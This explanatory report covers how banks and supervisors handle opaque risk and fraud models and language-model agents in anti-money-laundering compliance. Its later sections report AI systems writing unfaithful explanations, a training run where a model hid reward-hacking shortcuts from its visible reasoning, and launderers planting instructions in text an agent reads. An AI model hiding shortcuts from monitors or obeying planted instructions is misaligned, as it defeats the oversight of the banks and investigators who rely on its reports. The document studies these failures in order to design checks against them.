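Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Supervisors let some banks calculate part of the requirement with their own models. These banks have an incentive to favor models that underestimate risk, because they can then hold less capital. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, objected that a bank's ratings inspire no confidence if they come from a black box that the bank's own staff do not understand. Some banks have nevertheless moved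 toward such models. Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and certain exposures, or set a stricter output floor. An output floor stops a bank's own model from reducing its capital requirement too far below the result of a standard method.

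Suppose the standard method gives a bank £100 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk), and the bank's own model gives £60 billion. The current international floor is 72.5% of the standard result. A stricter floor, invented for this example, is 85%.

| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own model, with no floor | £60 billion | £4.8 billion |
| Floor of 72.5% | £72.5 billion | £5.8 billion |
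| Floor of 85% | £85 billion | £6.8 billion |
| Standard method | £100 billion | £8 billion |

A floor works even if nobody understands the model, because it limits how much the bank can gain from an error. It protects depositors and the financial system, but not an applicant whom the same model wrongly rates as risky.

### How other countries treat models that banks do not understand

Only a few countries have detailed guidelines on model risk, and many of those guidelines do not mention explainability by name. They still require banks to document a model's logic and have the model independently validated, which is hard when nobody can understand how it works.

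Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, is the most explicit that people should be able to understand a model. In its November 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, OSFI expected validators to make sure that a model's stakeholders could understand it. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a model that is hard to explain as more complex, and so riskier. In its 2023 principles, SS1/23, it also expects banks to understand a model's strengths and limits and to explain them to the model's users. A British bank can therefore use an opaque model but should expect to do more work to justify it.

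According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2024 guidance from the Swiss regulator FINMA describes closer checks where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. FINMA looked at what drove the results and how the system behaved under different conditions. A firm can study both without following every step of the calculation.

Singapore's principles on AI in finance deal with customers more directly than most model-risk rules do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore wants firms to give people a way to ask about decisions made with AI, appeal against them and request a review. It proposed wider guidelines on AI risk in November 2025.

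The guidelines differ most on models that banks buy from third parties. Japan's regulator concedes that validation may have to rely on the best information available. SR 11-7 let US banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule, which bars banks from considering a third party's model fit for purpose if they do not fully understand it.

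### Testing a model without its code or data

The Emirati rule would be difficult for many firms elsewhere. Half of respondents to the British survey, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, said they only partly understood their AI.

In SR 11-7, the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed a product, test results and a clear account of its limits. A bank also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business. In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. They still call it sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance, but they do not tell banks to require that evidence from vendors.

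A bank can learn a good deal about a vendor's model even if it can only submit payments and see the scores. It can take a camera purchase, raise the amount from £50 to £800 in small steps and watch for sudden jumps in the score. It can enter extreme values to find out where the model breaks down. It can also send the same 1,000 test payments every week. If the bank supplies all the model's inputs and the scores change, the vendor has probably altered the model.

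A bank learns more from benchmarking. Suppose the bank in the fraud profile builds its own additive model and runs both models for a day, with neither one blocking payments. Each model flags 4,000 payments, and 3,360 of the day's payments, flagged or not, later turn out to be fraudulent.

| | Payments flagged | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By both models | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Only by the vendor's model | 1,000 | 350 | 650 |
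| Only by the bank's model | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The vendor's model catches 2,750 frauds (82% recall), while the bank's own model catches 2,650 (79%). The bank can therefore estimate what the opaque model adds. It can also study the 650 legitimate payments that only the vendor's model flagged. If 400 of them went to the same type of merchant, the bank has found a likely fault without seeing the code, and it can ask the vendor about it or adjust the threshold for those merchants.

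The bank should test the model on payments made after the vendor finished training it. The vendor may have trained it on past payments from many banks, including this one, and it would then perform better on the bank's old payments than it will on new ones.

The bank cannot tell from scores alone whether the training data left out a group of customers. If the vendor adds information, such as a device's history at other banks, the bank cannot vary that information to see how it affects the scores. The bank's validators could get access to these details only if the vendor agreed.

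US supervisors are also revising their broader rules on suppliers. They published a draft on 11 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the public comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### One fraud model under three sets of rules

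Suppose banks in the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates buy the same fraud model, made of 250 decision trees. The vendor lets them submit payments and see scores, but keeps the trees and the training data secret. Assume that each supervisor applies its rules to this model, although national guidelines often focus on models that calculate capital. The American bank has $80 billion in assets.

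| | United States, SR 26-2 | Canada, 2023 draft of E-23 | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank should know about the model | Its design, development data and performance | How it arrives at its results, in terms the relevant people can understand | Its method, clearly set out for everyone with a stake in it, and the model as a whole |
| What it can do without the trees | Use interpretability measures or benchmarking, and monitor results | Use explanation tools, and show that staff understand the results | Little, unless the supervisor accepts tests as proof of full understanding |
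| If it still cannot explain the model | It can keep the model, and faces no criticism for departing from the guidance alone | Validators cannot confirm that people understand the model | The model is not fit for purpose |

The American bank could pass with the benchmark and a few months of results. If it had only $10 billion in assets, SR 26-2 would probably not apply to it. The Canadian bank would have to do more to explain the scores to its fraud analysts and managers. SHAP charts might be enough, although the retailer's analysts did not make better decisions with them. The Emirati bank would have to either persuade the vendor to disclose more or find another model.

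Disclosure might not be enough in the Emirates, because the bank's staff could not follow the model even if they saw all 250 trees. Read strictly, "fully understood" would bar banks from buying any model of this kind. A looser reading would require staff to know what data the vendor used, what the model is for, how it behaves and where it fails. This reading seems more sensible, because it rules out secrecy that prevents proper testing but permits complexity that a bank can manage.

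The strict rule gives a small Emirati bank something to bargain with. The bank can tell a vendor that it cannot legally rely on the model without more information, and a vendor that wants to sell in the country has a reason to provide it. An American bank has no such rule to cite. But if the vendor refuses, the Emirati bank has to use something else, such as the additive model from the benchmark. That model's recall is three percentage points lower, so at a bank the size of the one in the profile it would miss about 100 more frauds a day, worth roughly €2.8 million a year.

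## Language-model agents in compliance: systems that write their own explanations

The vendor's fraud model gives a bank a score, and the bank has to work out the reasons. Some banks now also use systems that write their own explanations. These systems rely on language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search of the bank's records, that it can use to complete a task in many steps. It can investigate an alert and explain the outcome in fluent English. But its neural network is far harder to follow than 250 decision trees, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined the outcome.

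### From the alert to the narrative

Suppose a bank gives an agent the alert about the restaurant owner's three cash deposits. The agent might proceed as follows:

1. It opens the customer's file, which gives expected cash takings of $100,000 a month.
2. It retrieves a year of transactions and finds similar deposits in most weeks.
3. It searches the news for the owner's name and finds a fraud conviction, but the convicted person has a different date of birth.
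4. It looks up the accounts the restaurant pays, which belong to food suppliers and a landlord.
5. It weighs these findings and closes the alert. If the money had gone to a company with no obvious business, it might have escalated the case to an investigator.
6. It writes a narrative for the bank's records, setting out the facts and the reason for closing.

If an investigator decides to report a customer, an agent can also draft the suspicious activity report. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) divide this work among several agents that plan the report, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check compliance. Another model assesses the draft for quality, and human investigators revise it. The researchers chose this design because language models can make up facts and explain themselves poorly.

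The bank does not fix the order of the searches in advance. *AMLBench* (2026) describes an agent that traces stolen money through blockchains (the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) and chooses each step like this:

aₜ = π(g, D, Hₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, π is the language model, g is the written guidance on tracing funds, D is a list describing the available tools, and Hₜ₋₁ is the case history so far. After each search, the software adds the result to the history and the model selects its next action. The investigation ends when the model stops searching and submits a result in the required format.

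The model therefore also decides when it has enough information to stop. If the agent had stopped after the second step, it would not have examined the accounts the restaurant pays, and its narrative could have read just as well.

### Agents in use at banks

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a US bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses two agents from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for detecting financial crime. One works on enhanced due diligence, the extra checks banks make on riskier customers, and the other on alerts about possible matches with sanctions lists. According to Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, the bank cut the time it spends on sanctions alerts by 50%. David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, said that gathering information by hand had given investigators "variable starting points".

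Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, describes the time saving more broadly, as covering research on fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The figure comes from the bank and its vendor, and it measures only time. A bank could halve its research time while wrongly closing more alerts, so the saving means little without an error rate.

FNBO is large enough to fall within the main scope of SR 26-2, but that guidance leaves each bank to control its own agents, as American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out.

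Bank of Singapore uses an agent to write reports on where clients' wealth came from. In Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool to automate source of wealth*, relationship manager Ruth Yeo recalls spending days sifting through emails and documents for these reports. Now Yeo only has to "verify the uploaded details and refine the writeup". Someone in this position can check that the details are right, but is less likely to notice that the agent left out an important email.

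The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has run trials of generative AI. Ten banks took part in the first round, and the Hong Kong government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) lists suspicious transaction reports among the planned uses. In the trials, banks could prepare these reports 30% to 80% faster, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. The HKMA has since warned that innovation in money-laundering controls "must be accompanied by accountability" (HKMA, 2026).

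### Fluent reasons and faithful ones

A language model learns from human-written text what a good closing note looks like. Such notes often mention expected turnover, so an agent can write a convincing paragraph about turnover even if the decision was based on something else.

The bank can test the restaurant narrative by changing the file and running the agent again. Suppose the stated reason for closing the alert is the expected takings of $100,000. If the bank lowers that figure to $20,000 and the agent still closes the alert, the stated reason was not needed for the decision. If the bank changes only the owner's nationality and the agent now escalates the case, nationality affected the decision. If the narratives from both of those runs mention only takings, they are unfaithful because they omit nationality.

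The format of a report can make the problem worse. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an agent instructed to give a direct answer first, then supporting details, then key findings. This order suits a busy analyst, but the model generates text in sequence, so it selects the supporting details after it has already given an answer.

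### Tests of written reasoning

For several years, researchers have tested models' written reasoning by changing inputs that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones.

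*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour, but it includes an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, citing her occupation as the dominant factor. When the researchers made her Black and divorced but left her occupation unchanged, the model reversed its prediction. Its original explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the researchers changed both at once, the example does not show which one mattered, but a bank would have reason to worry about either.

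Another test removes the stated reasons for a decision to see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied it to models that check whether patients qualify for clinical trials. The researchers edited the records of patients a model had rejected so that its stated reasons no longer applied. The best-performing model, GPT-4.1, changed its decision in 65.0% of these cases, so in the other 35.0% a patient who had resolved every stated reason would still have been rejected. GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5% of cases, and a specialised matching system in 48.9%.

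Such a result does not always mean the stated reasons were false. If a patient is both too old and too ill for a trial, a model that mentions only age will still reject the patient after the age is changed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) makes the related point that when a decision has several sufficient reasons, no single one is necessary, so removing them one at a time can make every reason look irrelevant. But an incomplete list of reasons can be as unhelpful as a false one to someone who relies on the explanation.

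A model's statement of what would have changed its decision is another piece of text that needs testing. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that researchers have to run the altered case in a new conversation. If the original answer is still in the model's context, it may influence the new one.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that when larger models named a change that would reverse their decision, the change was more likely to do so. But one way of prompting the models made their explanations look more like human ones and made them less faithful. A bank that rewrites an agent's instructions until its narratives sound right could accidentally make them less faithful too.

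### Google's training run

Developers train language models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead rewrite the test that the program was failing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Language about shortcuts became 61% less common, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

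Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety documentation. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run, so the model had not stopped taking shortcuts even though it mentioned them less. In a comparable run with no visible reasoning to penalise, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. The comparison suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

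If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 (26% more) at the end, someone who read only its reasoning would have missed 112 at the start and about 459 at the end. The reasoning also looked much cleaner by the end.

A bank could create similar pressure without meaning to. Suppose managers score an agent's narratives for tidiness, and the vendor retrains the agent on the ones that score well. A narrative containing "the deposits exceed expected takings, but the bank closed two earlier alerts" will score badly. The agent could earn a better score by investigating further, but it could also just leave out that admission of doubt, which would have shown a reviewer where to look. Google's experience suggests that the bank should reward correct decisions and complete evidence, and leave the agent's working notes out of the scoring.

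The visible reasoning of AI systems is becoming a weaker guide to what they do, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Checks that do not depend on the narrative

The software that runs an agent can log every search and every record returned. If the agent's narrative mentions a news search that is missing from the log, the bank has found a false statement. But the bank cannot tell from the log how much each record influenced the decision.

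A bank can require the agent to cite a record for every factual claim, and use ordinary software to check that the dates and amounts match those in the record. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested a system that has to cite evidence, and checked its explanations by altering the case.

| Measure | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Validity of citations | 0.98 |
| Support from the evidence | 0.88 |
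| Faithfulness when the case changes | 0.76 |
| Escalation decisions (F1) | 0.62 |

In the study, checking explanations against altered cases tied them more closely to the decisions than just requiring evidence did. The last row combines precision and recall into one number. If precision and recall were equal, the system would miss 38% of the cases it should escalate, and 38% of its escalations would be wrong. An agent can therefore cite its evidence almost perfectly and still make many wrong decisions.

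Running an agent repeatedly on the same alert shows how much its decision depends on chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the outcome can change from run to run. If an agent closes the restaurant's alert in 14 of 20 runs and escalates it in the other six, the case is borderline, even if each narrative sounds certain. A bank could send such cases to a person. Agreement across all 20 runs would not prove the agent right, because it might make the same mistake every time.

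In a blind re-review, an experienced investigator reviews a closed alert from the beginning without seeing the agent's decision or narrative. The investigator should also retrieve the records independently. An investigator who reads only the records the agent collected can judge whether they justify closing the alert, but will not discover an account that the agent never checked.

### What 300 clean reviews prove

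Suppose a bank picks 300 of an agent's closures at random, has investigators re-review them blind, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, but it cannot conclude that the agent makes no mistakes.

The table shows how this limit changes with the sample's size and result, and gives the hours of work at 45 minutes per review.

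| Closures reviewed | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 75 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 225 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 225 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 2,250 |

The limit applies to closures as a whole. If only 30 of the 300 involved money-transfer businesses, the error rate for those businesses could still be almost 10%. The sample is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform after the vendor updates the language model, so the bank would have to repeat the exercise.

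An agent can be wrong about only a small percentage of the alerts it closes and still miss a large share of the laundering. Suppose it handles 10,000 alerts, of which 500 involve real laundering, and closes 9,000. If 1% of the closures are wrong, it has dismissed 90 of the 500 real cases, or 18%.

The bank can measure this directly by mixing invented laundering cases into the agent's queue. If it adds 200 cases and the agent closes 36, the agent has missed 18% of them. The bank knows the right answers in advance, so it doesn't have to rely on investigators who may share the agent's mistakes. But these cases test only the kinds of laundering the bank has thought of, and they have to look real enough for the agent to treat them like any other case.

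Seeded cases are also convenient for testing faithfulness. The bank can create two versions of a case that differ only in the customer's nationality, then compare the decisions and narratives.

### The case for agents and the case against

Agents could ease the heavy workload of reviewing compliance alerts. According to Microsoft, a monitoring system at the Singaporean bank OCBC once raised more than 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month, most of them false positives. Each alert took about 45 minutes to review, which added up to 7,500 hours a month, roughly the work of 47 full-time investigators. OCBC later built an AI model that ranks alerts and automatically closes or postpones the less risky ones.

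People working through a queue of that size may leave poor records. At bunq, analysts closed some alerts without explanation, and the bank later struggled to justify its decisions to the Dutch central bank. An agent can write a full note for every alert and log every record it opened. A bank can also rerun the agent on an old case with one detail changed. People's accounts of their own motives are unreliable too, so an agent's explanations do not have to be perfectly faithful to be an improvement.

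However, a full record can discourage people from checking it. When volunteers and experts screened entries to a health competition, written rationales made them follow the AI's advice more often without improving their decisions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites research in which readers relied too much on wrong explanations. It also cites a benchmark on which judges were barely better than chance at spotting incomplete justifications. A bank should therefore be sceptical of any safeguard that consists of a person or a second language model reading the narrative and approving it.

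A faulty agent, like any faulty model, can affect thousands of customers at once. An agent also reads text written by outsiders, such as payment references and company websites. A launderer could plant a false explanation there, or instructions to the agent. Banks need to be able to stop an agent quickly when something goes wrong, but many in the 2026 survey of banking leaders had no defined kill switch for their models.

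Staff may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in compliance increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated information. Analysts learn this partly by investigating cases themselves, and they get less practice if they mostly edit an agent's drafts. Regular blind re-reviews would help maintain those skills as well as measure errors.

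A bank could avoid some of these problems by letting the agent collect facts but not decide what they mean. The clinical-trial researchers built a similar system, VERDICT, which derives both its decision and its reasons from formalised inputs. As long as those inputs are correct, the reasons match the decision by construction, as they do in an additive model. For the restaurant, an agent could extract the expected takings, the deposits and the types of business the restaurant pays, and a readable rule could determine whether to close the alert. Reviewers would then mainly check the facts against the records and look for anything the agent missed. The bank would give up some of the agent's flexibility, since a fixed rule cannot respond to a suspicious detail that nobody anticipated.
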